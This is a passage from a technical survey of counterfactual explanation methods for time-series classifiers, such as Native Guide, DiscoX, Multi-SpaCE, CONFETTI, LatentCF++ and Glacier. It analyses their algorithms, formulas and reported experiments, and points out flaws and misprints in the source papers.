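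The L∞ result is more informative. Wachter-style counterfactuals were consistently farther from the input than the neighbour was, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that spikes are the cause. However, the search used Nelder–Mead, which works poorly with hundreds of values, so a gradient search might have done better.

The second experiment measured realism with four outlier tests. One of them applied a one-class support vector machine to the matrix profile, which records how far each short window of a series is from its closest match. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals flagged by this test and by the isolation forest:

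| Dataset | Isolation forest: Wachter | Isolation forest: Native Guide | Matrix profile: Wachter | Matrix profile: Native Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 15 | 9 | 61 | 34 |
| Chinatown | 48 | 37 | 87 | 22 |
| Coffee | 41 | 37 | 43 | 21 |
| ECG200 | 28 | 26 | 44 | 13 |
| GunPoint | 23 | 20 | 57 | 30 |

Across four tests and five datasets, Native Guide had fewer outliers than this baseline in 18 of 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. It is harder to tell how realistic its counterfactuals are, because the experiment did not apply the tests to the unedited neighbours, which are real series. Chinatown's training set is so small that many of the 37 percent flagged there could be false alarms.

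Delaney and colleagues also generated several explanations for one input by using the second-nearest neighbour as the guide, then the third-nearest, and so on. They showed this with an example but did not measure how much the explanations differed.

### Choosing segments by entropy or by how unusual they are

AB-CF, which Li, Bahri and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Attention-Based Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series*, also copies from the nearest unlike neighbour but doesn't need importance scores from inside a network. According to *M-CELS*, it ranks segments by Shannon entropy and replaces the k most important ones. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

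H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. To score a segment, the method presumably blanks out the rest of the series and runs the classifier. A low entropy then means that the classifier strongly favors one class based on that segment.

Entropy does not depend on which class a segment points to. A segment that points clearly to the target class has the same low entropy as one that points clearly to the original class, but replacing the one that points to the target is unlikely to help. A mostly blank series is also unlike anything in the training data, so the probabilities predicted for it may not mean much. Li and colleagues report in the method's code repository, *AB-CF* (2023), that it beat competing methods on validity, proximity, sparsity, contiguity and efficiency across seven UEA datasets.

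DiscoX chooses segments without using the classifier. It compares each window of the input with every window of the same length in the target class's training series. The discord is the window whose closest match is farthest away. DiscoX moves the discord towards its closest match in steps of 1 percent and checks the label after each step. If a full replacement doesn't flip the label, it adds the next discord and starts again. The window length is 10 percent of the series. For GunPoint, this is 15 points, so the worst case is about 13,600 classifier queries.

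The match can come from any position in any series, so DiscoX may combine pieces of many series. This gives it more options than Native Guide, but it loses Native Guide's guarantee of success. Even after DiscoX has replaced every segment, the classifier may still not put the result in the target class.

Bahri et al. tested DiscoX in *Discord-based counterfactual explanations for time series*, using datasets that their classifiers labelled almost perfectly. With a ResNet as the classifier, the single-channel results were:

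| Dataset | Classes | Native Guide: failures | Native Guide: values changed | DiscoX: failures | DiscoX: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BME | 3 | 67% | 67% | 50% | 78% |
| Coffee | 2 | 54% | 54% | 0% | 28% |
| GunPoint | 2 | 51% | 51% | 1% | 32% |
| InsectEPGRegularTrain | 3 | 68% | 48% | 0% | 67% |
| Meat | 3 | 67% | 68% | 3% | 58% |
| Plane | 7 | 86% | 67% | 5% | 57% |
| ShapeletSim | 2 | 50% | 86% | 2% | 56% |
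| Trace | 4 | 75% | 50% | 6% | 45% |

Native Guide's failure rate is high for a method that should always succeed, partly because Bahri et al. counted it as a failure when Native Guide returned the whole neighbour. The rates are also about 1/2 for datasets with two classes, 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four and 6/7 for seven, as they would be if the method succeeded for only one target class per dataset. Bahri et al. observed this on two datasets: every success had Arabica as the target on Coffee and Chicken as the target on Meat.

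On BME, Coffee and GunPoint, the share of changed values also equals the failure rate. When Native Guide fails, it returns the neighbour, which changes practically every value, so its successes must have changed almost nothing. This is consistent with the plots, where its Arabica counterfactuals still look like Robusta. A classifier that assigned one fixed class to almost any edited input would produce these results, so the cause may be a fault in the experiment rather than in Native Guide. However, the same calculation fails on Plane and Trace, where Native Guide changed fewer values than its failures alone should account for.

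The evidence for DiscoX itself is better. Arabica spectra have three peaks of descending height, while in Robusta spectra the middle peak is the highest. DiscoX converted each pattern into the other. It did much worse on multichannel data with MrSQM, a classifier based on symbolic patterns, failing in 50 to 85 percent of attempts.

DiscoX's counterfactuals were not clearly more realistic than Native Guide's. With the ResNet, the two methods had the same average rank on the local outlier factor. With MrSQM, for which Native Guide used blending, Native Guide had fewer outliers on four datasets and DiscoX on one, with one tie. The results for the seventh dataset, Coffee, are unusable because the paper prints L1 distances from another table (12.92 and 8.66) in place of the outlier shares.

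### Shapelets as the unit of change

SETS uses shapelets to decide what to remove and what to insert. It first mines the training data for shapelets that occur in only one class and records where in the series each one usually occurs. For a given input, it works through the channels one by one, starting with those that have the most informative shapelets.

In each channel, SETS replaces shapelets of the original class with the values of the nearest target-class neighbour at the same time steps, then inserts target-class shapelets at their usual positions. It rescales each piece to the channel's range and checks the label as it goes. If no single channel is enough, the original algorithm can try every combination of channels. tscf-eval stops at three by default, so it may find nothing where the original would succeed.

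*Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* tested SETS on solar flares. Each of the 1,354 samples contains 12 hours of magnetic measurements, and the classifier predicts the strength of the largest flare in the following 12 hours. The average L1 distance from the original series was 91 for SETS counterfactuals and 2,132 for CoMTE's. The one-class support vector machine flagged 6 percent of SETS counterfactuals and 82 percent of CoMTE's as outliers, but the isolation forest flagged almost none from either method.

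The sparsity results are harder to interpret because they don't fit the paper's other figures. The paper describes sparsity as the number of changed time steps across all channels and gives an average of 9.3 for SETS. If the largest change averages 2.6, nine changes add up to about 25 at most, far less than the L1 distance of 91, so the sparsity figure must measure something else.

The paper also goes too far in concluding that an extremely powerful flare will follow whenever one of two shapelets appears. The shapelets come from a four-hour random search and are exclusive to the class of extremely powerful flares only in the training data, which includes about 200 of them.

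SG-CF uses a shapelet as a guide instead of copying it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* as the Wachter loss with an extra term. In simplified form, this is

L = λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + μ · ‖x′[a:b] − S‖

where S is a shapelet of the target class, x′[a:b] is the segment it should resemble, and μ sets how strongly the loss pulls that segment towards it. The segment can end up anywhere between its original form and the shapelet, so the change can be smaller than a full copy. On the other hand, the search can stop without flipping the label, as any Wachter-style search can.

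Karlsson and colleagues could calculate the required change directly because they read the forest's internal tests. To bring a series within a test's threshold θ of a shapelet S, the algorithm takes the closest segment s and moves it along the straight line towards S until it is slightly inside the threshold:

s′ = S + (θ − ε) · (s − S) / ‖s − S‖

If the shapelet is S = (0, 2, 0), the segment is s = (0, 0, 0), θ = 1.2 and ε = 0.2, the distance between them must fall from 2 to θ − ε = 1, so the new segment is (0, 1, 0). The paper prints the difference as S − s, which would give (0, 3, 0), on the far side of the shapelet. If the path requires the shapelet to be absent, the algorithm moves every segment that is too close out to a distance of θ + ε.

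The algorithm does this for every path in every tree that leads to the target class. It then runs the whole forest on the resulting series, starting with the one closest to the input, and stops at the first one that flips the majority vote. It may find none, because each candidate follows a path in only one of the 100 trees. Later edits along a path can also undo earlier ones. The irreversible version prevents this by locking each edited segment, but it may then be unable to satisfy the remaining tests.

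On 26 two-class UCR datasets, the average Euclidean distance was 2.3 for the reversible version and 2.5 for the irreversible one, compared with 9.0 for the nearest neighbour in the target class. The neighbour was closer on some datasets, such as Wine, where its distance was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for the reversible version. The segment edits changed 57 percent of the time points in the reversible version and 49 percent in the irreversible one. Karlsson and colleagues report no success rates, so it is unclear how often the forest had no suitable path.

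### Generated pieces in Time-CF

Huang and colleagues use shapelets only to decide where to edit. Their method, Time-CF, trains a TimeGAN on the training series from all classes except the input's. It then generates complete artificial series, cuts from them the interval where a shapelet of the input's class occurred in the training data, and pastes that piece into the input. Among the candidates that flip the label, it returns the one with the fewest changed values.

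Time-CF takes the interval to replace from the training series in which it found the shapelet. If the same pattern occurs later in the input, the method may replace the wrong part. It also replaces only one interval at a time and never extends it, so it finds no counterfactual if no single replacement flips the label.

Huang and colleagues tested Time-CF on four two-class datasets with four kinds of classifier. It made the smallest L1 changes on every dataset and edited far fewer points than Native Guide. Its success rate was poor on Wafer, where one class is much rarer than the other, presumably because the TimeGAN had too few training examples. The realism results are biased towards Time-CF, because Huang and colleagues kept only the counterfactuals with the lowest outlier rates before comparing them.

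The eight variants differ in what they need and in when they come back empty-handed:

| Method | Access | Main fixed choices | Finds nothing when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Guide, window | importance scores and labels | first window length, growth step | the classifier doesn't put the neighbour in the target class |
| Native Guide, blend | scores, or labels for two classes | weight step of 0.01 | the classifier doesn't put the neighbour in the target class |
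| AB-CF | scores | segment length, number of segments k | replacing all k segments is not enough |
| DiscoX | labels | window of 10% of the series | the finished patchwork keeps another label |
| SETS | labels | shapelets of up to 50% of the series, mining time | no combination of channels works |
| SG-CF | usually gradients | shapelet, loss weights | the search stops too early |
| Shapelet-forest tweaking | all tree tests | ε, set to 1 in the experiments | no single path wins the majority vote |
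| Time-CF | labels | number of shapelets and generated series | no single replacement works |

### Where the copied piece meets the original

A recorded neighbour is realistic by definition, as Delaney and colleagues argue, but a series that is part neighbour and part input may not be. Suppose a copied window starts at time a. The step into the window is

n(a) − x(a−1) = [n(a) − n(a−1)] + [n(a−1) − x(a−1)]

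The first bracket is the neighbour's normal step from one point to the next. The second is the gap between the two curves just before the window starts. If consecutive values normally differ by 0.05 and the gap is 0.5, the step at the join is about ten times the usual size.

None of the selection rules above accounts for this gap. Native Guide stops growing its window as soon as the label flips, wherever the edges are. One simple fix would be to extend each edge to the nearest point where the curves cross, though this would change a few more values.

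DiscoX standardises windows before comparing them, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) count as a perfect match. As described, it then copies the match without adjusting its level, so replacing the first window with the second would create a jump of about 10. DiscoX often moves the window only part of the way towards the match, which shrinks the jump in proportion.

A jump can also flip the label by itself. Convolutional filters respond strongly to sudden steps, so the classifier may react to the edge of the window rather than to its contents, and the explanation would then attribute the new label to the wrong feature. An easy test is to smooth a few points on either side of each join and run the classifier again. If the original label returns, the copied shape was not enough on its own to change the label.

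Common realism tests can miss such jumps. An isolation forest splits on one time point at a time, so it may accept two adjacent values that are each ordinary, even if no real series jumps from one to the other. The matrix profile is better suited because it compares short windows, and it flagged 13 to 34 percent of Native Guide's counterfactuals as outliers. The CELS results are more direct evidence, because removing the hard switches usually reduced outliers.

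Misalignment can do more damage than a jump. Suppose the input has a heartbeat peak at time step 40 and the neighbour has one at step 48. Copying the neighbour's steps 44 to 52 into the input adds a second heartbeat, and copying steps 36 to 44 instead removes the only one, even though every value comes from a real recording.

The choice of distance can make misaligned peaks more likely. Delaney and colleagues picked neighbours by Euclidean distance, which penalises shifted peaks. tscf-eval uses DTW by default, which tolerates them. This suits the blending version, which aligns the series first, but a user who switches to window copying and keeps the default distance may get a neighbour whose peaks are in different places. Many UCR datasets contain series already cut and aligned, so benchmarks probably understate the problem for continuous recordings.

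### Using a whole recording instead

Returning a complete recording avoids both problems. *COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations* (Zannotti, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) presents CORTEX, which appears to do this for seizure detection from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. CORTEX represents each recording as a graph that changes over time, retrieves relevant past recordings, and filters them by structural difference, distance in time, and the robustness of the resulting explanation. If the classifier detects a seizure, the counterfactual would be an earlier recording that it labels seizure-free.

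Zannotti and colleagues report 3.73 times the validity of state-of-the-art methods, 6.32 times their fidelity, and no implausible counterfactuals. Validity cannot exceed 100 percent, so the methods they compared against reached at most 27 percent, which is a weak baseline on this data. The lack of implausible counterfactuals is unsurprising if the counterfactuals are real recordings.

Like any unedited neighbour, though, a real EEG may differ from the input at every electrode and every moment, so a neurologist still has to work out which differences affect the classification. CORTEX also cannot return a counterfactual if no recording in the archive has the other label and passes all the filters.

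## Choosing segments by evolutionary search

Native Guide edits only one window, and AB-CF and DiscoX use windows of a fixed length. A genetic search can edit any number of segments, of any length and at any position, but it has far more combinations to consider. A series of 150 points has 11,325 possible windows but about 10⁴⁵ (2¹⁵⁰) possible selections of points, so the search can only sample those selections.

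### A fitness function for masks

Refoyo and Luengo (2024), in *Sub-SpaCE*, represent each selection as a binary mask m with one entry per time point. If n is the nearest unlike neighbour, the candidate is

x′ₜ = nₜ if mₜ = 1, and xₜ if mₜ = 0

The genetic algorithm evolves a population of masks by crossover and mutation, as TSEvo does with whole series, but it ranks them by a single number, the fitness:

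F(m) = α p(x′) − βS − ηG − λO − ν · [x′ misses the target class]

Here p(x′) is the probability of the target class, S is the share of ones in the mask, G depends on the number of segments, and O measures how much stranger x′ looks than the original. The last bracket is 1 if x′ misses the target class and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β, η and λ add up to 1, and ν is a large number.

The segment term is

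G = (number of segments / (T/2))^γ

with γ = 0.25 in the experiments. For T = 150, one segment gives G = 0.34 and two give 0.40, an increase of 0.064. Going from ten segments to eleven adds only 0.015. The small exponent therefore puts most of the pressure on masks that already have few segments. As printed, the formula counts a segment wherever a 0 is followed by a 1, so it misses a segment that starts at the first time point. A mask that copies the whole neighbour would count as having none.

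The outlier term uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error e. Refoyo and Luengo print the term as

O = min(0, e(x′) − e(x)) / e_max

where e_max is the largest error on the training set. This formula does the opposite of what they describe. If the error rises from 2 to 3, the minimum is 0 and the mask pays no penalty. If it falls from 2 to 1.5, O is negative, and subtracting it rewards the mask. The text says that the term penalises departures from the data and that every term lies between 0 and 1, both of which fit max(0, …) and not min(0, …). It is almost certainly a misprint. With the maximum, a counterfactual pays only for being stranger than its original, so an input that is already unusual can have an equally unusual counterfactual at no cost.

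### Why mutations only move the edges

An ordinary genetic algorithm mutates a mask by flipping random entries. In a mask of 150 entries with one segment of 15 ones, flipping any of the 13 ones inside the segment splits it in two, and flipping any of the 133 zeros that don't touch it creates an isolated one-point edit. Only four flips, at the two ends of the segment or just outside them, leave the number of segments unchanged. About 97 percent of random flips would add a segment and lower the fitness, usually without much effect on the classifier's output.

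Mutation in Sub-SpaCE therefore only lengthens or shortens existing segments. Neighbouring masks then have similar fitness, and Refoyo and Luengo say that this made the search faster and more stable. The disadvantage is that mutation can't start a segment in a new place. The search can only change a new place if the initial population or crossover supplies a segment there, or if an existing segment grows to reach it.

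If no mask has reached the target class after a set number of generations, the search restarts with more ones in the initial masks. After enough restarts, the masks copy the whole neighbour, which is also Native Guide's fallback.

### Pareto fronts

The weights in the fitness function determine which counterfactual the search selects, and good weights are hard to know in advance. In the four-point example, the input is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the neighbour is (0, 2, 0, 1). The mask 0100 copies only the neighbour's second value and gives a target probability of 0.73. The mask 0110 also copies the third value, which raises the probability to 0.88. Ignoring the outlier term, 0110 has the higher fitness if β is less than 0.6α, and 0100 does if β is greater.

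Multi-SpaCE, which Refoyo and Luengo released in January 2025, avoids choosing weights by keeping the objectives separate, as TSEvo does. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Here are four masks from the example, judged on three objectives:

| Mask | Target probability | Values copied | Segments | Front |
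|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | first |
| 0110 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 | first |
| 0111 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 | second |
| 0101 | 0.73 | 2 | 2 | second |

Neither 0100 nor 0110 dominates the other, because 0100 copies fewer values and 0110 has a higher probability. 0110 dominates 0111, which copies an extra value without raising the probability. 0100 and 0110, the two masks on the first front, both dominate 0101.

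Non-dominated sorting removes the first front, finds the front of what remains, and repeats until every candidate has a rank. 0111 and 0101 don't dominate each other, so they form the second front. Multi-SpaCE uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that fills the next population front by front. When a front doesn't fit completely, NSGA-II keeps the candidates in less crowded regions, which maintains variety in the population. The user receives the final front and can choose between a sparser counterfactual and one that the classifier assigns to the target class with higher confidence.

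### Validity as a constraint

The unchanged input, mask 0000, has a target probability of only 0.05, but it copies no values and has no segments, so no other mask can dominate it. If target probability is just one more objective, the original series therefore stays on the first front throughout the search, even though it explains nothing. TSEvo has this problem in principle, because the unchanged input is also optimal on two of its three objectives. Wachter's loss has a similar weakness when λ is too small.

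Multi-SpaCE instead adds a penalty of 100 to every objective of a candidate that misses the target class. The objectives lie between 0 and 1, so any valid candidate dominates any invalid one. Once the population contains one valid candidate, the whole first front is valid. In Sub-SpaCE, the weighted terms can differ by at most 1 between two candidates, so any ν above 1 also ranks every valid candidate above every invalid one.

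Until the first valid mask appears, the penalty doesn't guide the search, because it applies equally to every candidate. Sparse masks far from the boundary then rank as highly as fuller masks close to it, so Multi-SpaCE relies on the same restarts as Sub-SpaCE. The guarantee also depends on the neighbour. If the classifier doesn't put the neighbour, or any mixture of it with the input, in the target class, the algorithm as printed would restart forever.

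Refoyo and Luengo argue that validity has to be a strict requirement, because sparsity and proximity mean nothing for a series that isn't a counterfactual. The low L1 distances of failed searches in earlier comparisons support this. But when the only valid masks copy nearly the whole neighbour, a method with this requirement returns one of them and still scores 100 percent validity, which can hide how difficult the case was. Validity therefore needs to be read together with the share of changed values.

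### From a shared mask to one mask per channel

When a series has several channels, they can share one mask or each have their own. A shared mask has T entries and copies all channels of the neighbour at the selected time points. Separate masks have C×T entries in total, which makes them more flexible but much harder to search. For the gesture dataset NATOPS, which has 24 channels of 51 points, a shared mask has 51 entries and separate masks have 1,224.

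Refoyo and Luengo tried both a mask shared by all channels and a separate mask for each channel, and got the best results by using one after the other. Multi-SpaCE starts with the shared mask and lengthens and shortens its segments. It then gives each channel its own copy of the mask and switches to a pruning mutation, which removes whole segments from individual channels. If only three of 24 channels matter in some interval, pruning can restore the other 21 to their original values.

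The two stages have opposite effects on consistency between channels. A shared mask preserves the equality between ECG leads I, II and III, because at any moment all three come from the same recording, but pruning one of the three breaks it. The autoencoder can discourage such edits if it has learned how the leads depend on each other, but the method has no rule against them.

Refoyo and Luengo tested Multi-SpaCE on 25 UCR and UEA datasets against baselines including Native Guide, AB-CF, DiscoX and Glacier. Multi-SpaCE reached perfect validity on every dataset. They attribute the lower validity of AB-CF and DiscoX to greedy, fixed-length edits, and Glacier's to using validity as a loss term. Multi-SpaCE's design guarantees perfect validity whenever the neighbour is valid, so this result is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are good.

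The default search evaluates a population of 100 masks for 100 generations, or about 10,000 queries per input before any restarts. Each candidate must also pass through the autoencoder.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Myocardial Infarction Classification from ECG Signals*, Refoyo, Calderón and Luengo trained a neural network to distinguish heart attack patients from healthy people, with 95 percent accuracy, and applied Multi-SpaCE to it. The method found a valid counterfactual for every test recording, with an average target probability of 0.84 and changes typically in three to five places. A cardiologist could inspect that many places, but these preliminary results don't include any cardiologist's judgement.

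### Generating the segment's content

*TX-Gen* (Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2024) computes new values for a segment, whereas a mask can only select one of two recorded values at each point. Each candidate consists of three whole numbers: the start of the segment, its end, and the index of a reference series. A candidate therefore stays the same size however long the series is, while a mask needs an entry for every point.

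TX-Gen chooses its references by the classifier's output, not by their shape. Among the series with a different predicted class, it takes the four whose class probabilities are closest to those of the input. The distance is

D(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

where P and Q are two sets of class probabilities, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). Suppose the classifier gives the input probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A reference with 0.45 and 0.55 is at a distance of 0.42, and one with 0.05 and 0.95 is at 0.79. The rule prefers the first, so it selects series about which the classifier is unsure.

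To fill the segment, TX-Gen takes the difference between the reference and the input, d = r − x, over the segment and a few points on either side. It fits an autoregressive model, which predicts each value of d from the values before it. With one previous value, the prediction is

d̂ₜ = c + φ dₜ₋₁

and the new values are x′ₜ = xₜ + d̂ₜ. Huang and colleagues describe this as smoothing, which is right inside the segment, but it doesn't close the gap at the edges. If the two curves are 0.5 apart just before the segment, φ = 0.9 and c = 0, the first new value is still 0.45 above the input's. The jump is only slightly smaller than with a direct copy.

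The search has two objectives. One is the distance D from the candidate to its closest reference, or 1.01 if the label hasn't flipped. The other is the average of the share of changed points and a scaled L2 distance. When the references are uncertain, minimising D steers the search towards uncertain counterfactuals.

The penalty of 1.01 applies to only one objective, unlike the penalty in Multi-SpaCE. An invalid candidate can therefore stay on the Pareto front if it changes the input less than every valid candidate does. Huang and colleagues still report a validity of 1.00 everywhere, so they presumably discard such candidates or count an input as solved once it has one valid counterfactual.

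TX-Gen was tested on seven UCR datasets with two classifiers, one using Catch22, a set of 22 summary features, and the other a forest of decision trees. Among the baselines, AB-CF flipped 74 to 100 percent of the labels. TSEvo flipped 7 to 56 percent, far below its 100 percent in Höllig's tests. TX-Gen changed 1.6 to 12 percent of the values on average, compared with 31 to 87 percent for AB-CF. It also found 4 to 25 different valid counterfactuals per input, while each baseline returned one.

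None of the five measures in the experiment assesses realism, so the paper's claim that the references improve plausibility remains untested. On Coffee with the Catch22 classifier, TX-Gen changed fewer than five of the 286 points on average. A change that small might mark the part of the spectrum that matters, or it might merely push one summary feature over a threshold. The low sparsity figure is consistent with both.

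TX-Gen also needs about 20,000 queries, more than the 2,500 you would get by multiplying its population of 50 by its 50 generations. Each generation produces 100 offspring and tries each with all four references, which takes 400 queries.

### Narrowing the search to one window

CONFETTI (Paredes Cetina and colleagues, AAAI, March 2026) reduces the search space before the genetic algorithm starts. It picks a nearest unlike neighbour whose predicted probability for the target class is at least θ, and stops if there is none. It then runs Native Guide's window search on all channels at once, guided by the neighbour's class activation maps. This search starts with two time points and stops when the candidate's probability for the target class also reaches θ.

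A genetic algorithm then looks for a smaller set of edits inside the window. It uses NSGA-III, a relative of NSGA-II that spreads candidates along fixed reference directions, and accepts only candidates that reach θ. The printed procedure repeats this search for different window lengths, halving the range of lengths each time. No counterfactual it returns changes more values than the first window did. The setting α affects only how CONFETTI picks one counterfactual from the final set, by determining whether sparsity or target probability counts for more.

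Inside the window, CONFETTI flips single mask entries at random, which Sub-SpaCE is designed to avoid. Because CONFETTI also has no objective for the number of segments, the result can switch repeatedly between the input and the neighbour. Comparing CELS with Info-CELS showed that such hard switches tend to produce more outliers.

Like Native Guide, CONFETTI needs access to the network's internals when it uses class activation maps. Paredes Cetina and colleagues treat the maps as optional and call the version without them model-agnostic. That version still compares the target probability with θ, so it needs at least the model's scores, not just its labels.

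The main experiments used the maps, two convolutional networks, and seven UEA datasets. Averages for the first network were:

| Method | Validity | Values changed | L1 | Drop to original class¹ | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFETTI, α = 0, θ = 0.51 | 1.00 | 12% | 100 | 0.59 | 204 |
| CONFETTI, α = 0.5, θ = 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% | 112 | 0.69 | 200 |
| CONFETTI, α = 0.5, θ = 0.95 | 1.00 | 19% | 146 | 0.97 | 224 |
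| CoMTE | 0.93 | 46% | 284 | 0.86 | 341 |
| SETS | 0.77 | 98% | 924 | 0.76 | 84 |
| TSEvo | 0.80 | 99% | 955 | 0.80 | 8,625 |

¹ One minus the probability that the classifier still gives to the original class. Higher values mean a more decisive change.

CONFETTI's counterfactuals were less decisive than CoMTE's at θ = 0.51, but sparser and more decisive at θ = 0.95. Raising θ from 0.51 to 0.95 increased the share of changed values by only about four percentage points, which suggests that a few extra well-placed edits are enough to make these networks confident.

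The only realism measure was the neighbour test that Höllig used. Every method scored 0.99 on it, including SETS and TSEvo, which left at least a fifth of the labels unchanged, so the scores don't show whether CONFETTI's scattered edits look natural.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues also ran CONFETTI without the activation maps. Validity stayed at 1.00, but the average L1 distance rose by 36 percent for one network and 52 percent for the other, and the run time rose by 36 and 27 percent respectively. For the first network, the method found no counterfactual for 0.6 percent of the inputs, probably because this version never tries a window longer than half the series and so can't fall back on the whole neighbour. Access to the network's internals makes the search faster and its results closer to the input, but the search works reasonably well without it.

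### What the queries buy

Genetic search can score each candidate by the exact number of values and segments it changes. Gradient methods can't minimise these counts directly, because a count stays constant until a value returns exactly to its original. They minimise a substitute instead and often round the result afterwards. After rounding, many of the counterfactuals from CELS no longer changed the classifier's label. A mask search doesn't need rounding, because the classifier evaluates the same series that the user will see.

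The search also works on forests and other models without useful gradients, as the TX-Gen experiments show. In principle, a mask search could even work without scores, by starting from the mask that copies the whole neighbour and removing edits as long as the label stays the same.

A Pareto front is useful if the user wants to see more than one way to change the label. In Multi-SpaCE, though, all the alternatives on the front copy from the same neighbour, so they differ only in where they edit the series. TX-Gen's four references allow more variety, but someone still has to choose among up to 25 curves.

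Whether 10,000 queries are practical depends mostly on the classifier. At a millisecond per query, the 10,000 queries in a default Multi-SpaCE search take ten seconds. If a remote service takes a tenth of a second per query, one explanation takes 17 minutes and a thousand take more than 11 days. Sending each generation as a batch of 100 can shorten this considerably, but it doesn't help if the service charges or limits users by the query. An alarm that a nurse has to assess within a minute would require a fast local model.

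Long series make the problem worse because each query takes longer and covers a smaller part of the search space, even if the number of queries stays the same. CONFETTI's run times come from series of at most 207 points, so they are a poor basis for predicting run times on recordings with tens of thousands of points. They do show that restricting the search can save a lot of time, since TSEvo, which searches the whole series, took 25 to 43 times as long.

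## Changing latent codes and signal components

Methods that copy pieces of recorded series leave joins between the pieces and can combine channels that never occurred together. A decoder trained on real series avoids these joins because it generates every value of a new series at once.

### Searching through a decoder

*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and Barr, 2020) proposed the basic procedure as a simple baseline. The procedure encodes the input, moves the code by gradient descent until the decoded series reaches the desired class probability, and returns that series. The classifier must be differentiable, because the gradient runs from its output back through the decoder to the code. The method also needs an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data.

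LatentCF++, a 2021 method from the group that later built Glacier, adapts this to single-channel series with two classes. If E is the encoder, D the decoder and u the code, the search starts from u = E(x) and repeats these steps:

1. Decode the code into a series D(u).
2. Compute the classifier's probability p for the target class.
3. Stop if p has reached the threshold τ, normally 0.5.
4. Otherwise, update u to reduce (p − τ)², using the optimiser Adam.

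The loss has no term for distance from the original, so the result stays close to the input only because the search starts from the input's own latent code and stops early. The developers say the method needs only the prediction function, but step 4 follows the gradient through the classifier, so the method needs either gradient access or a gradient approximated from the classifier's scores.

The slope of the squared loss with respect to the classifier's raw output z is 2(p − τ) · p(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero near the boundary. In the four-point example, the slope has a size of 0.041 at the start, where p is 0.047, and 0.005 when p reaches 0.49. Plain gradient descent therefore slows down as it approaches the boundary and may stop just short of it. Adam slows down much less because it scales its steps by the size of recent gradients.

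LatentCF++ with a convolutional autoencoder and the Adam optimiser flipped an average of 99.2 percent of the labels across 40 UCR datasets. The original Latent-CF procedure, with the same kind of networks but plain gradient descent, flipped fewer than 20 percent, and so did plain gradient descent on the raw values. The improvement over Latent-CF therefore came from the optimiser and the stopping rule, not from the latent space. The test did not include Adam on raw values, so it can't show whether latent codes are easier to search than raw values.

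Most of the counterfactuals barely crossed the decision boundary, with an average target probability of about 0.52. On 20 of the larger datasets, their average Euclidean distance from the input was 0.39, compared with 0.29 for shapelet-forest tweaking, which explained a different classifier. With a recurrent autoencoder, the distance was 2.54. That autoencoder also reconstructed most datasets least accurately, which probably accounts for much of the extra distance.

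### What the decoder changes by itself

An autoencoder rarely rebuilds its input exactly, so D(E(x)) already differs from x at nearly every time point before the search begins. This difference alone can change the label. In the four-point classifier, the input (0, 1.1, 0.5, 0) has z = −0.3 and the original label. If the autoencoder is off by 0.1 at each point and returns (0.1, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1), then z = 0.1 and the reconstruction has the target label.

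LatentCF++ would stop at its first check and return this series as a counterfactual. The counterfactual would count as valid, and its Euclidean distance of 0.2 would look excellent, but the changes would only show where the autoencoder is inaccurate.

The problem is easy to detect by classifying D(E(x)) before the search. If the label has not changed yet, comparing the final series with D(E(x)) instead of x separates the search's changes from the reconstruction error. Another option is to add only the search's changes to the original:

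x′ = x + D(u′) − D(E(x))

where u′ is the final code. If the code does not move, this returns the input exactly. The drawback is that the sum is no longer a decoder output, so it may be less realistic, and its label needs checking again.

Even with a perfect autoencoder, small moves in the latent space usually change many time points. For a small move Δu,

D(u + Δu) ≈ D(u) + J Δu

where column j of the matrix J lists how much each value of the series responds to the j-th number in the code. In a decoder with a fully connected or recurrent layer, one code number can affect the whole series. Convolutional decoders work more locally. With the layers that LatentCF++ used, one position in the code affects at most 18 neighbouring time points. But Adam's first step moves almost every code number by about the same amount, however little that number matters to the classifier, so the whole series still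 changes.

The convolutional autoencoder in that test also did not compress the series. Its encoder shortens the series to a quarter of its length but keeps 32 numbers at each remaining position, so a series of 100 points gets a code of 800 numbers. With a code this large, the decoder may be able to produce many series that look nothing like the training data.

Schlegel and Seidl write that latent methods capture long-range patterns that are hard to enforce on raw values, but that the results depend heavily on the quality of the learned representation. The LatentCF++ paper reports that good networks were hard to train on datasets with fewer than 500 series, which make up much of the UCR archive.

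### Glacier on raw values and on codes

Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, add the missing distance term and let the user steer where the changes go. The loss is

L = w · (prediction loss) + (1 − w) · (weighted distance from x)

The prediction loss measures how far the target probability is from the threshold. The distance term gives each time point its own weight, which is higher where changes are less desirable. The main experiments set w and the threshold to 0.5.

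Glacier has four variants. The example-specific variant chooses which segments to favour for changes in each input, and the global variant makes one choice for the whole dataset. The uniform variant discourages changes throughout the series, and the unconstrained variant allows them anywhere.

tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier* shows one way to choose the segments. It splits the series at up to ten change points and replaces random combinations of segments with a neutral background signal. A linear model then estimates how much each segment supports the original class. The quarter with the least support (three of 11 segments, for example) can change freely, while changing the rest incurs a penalty.

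This rule protects the segments that most support the original prediction, where a change would often be most effective. In the four-point example with x = (0, 0, 1, 0), raising the second point by 1.5 reaches the boundary. If only the third point is free, it has to fall by 3 to reach the boundary. A latent search can follow such rules only roughly, because changing one number in the latent code may affect both free and protected segments.

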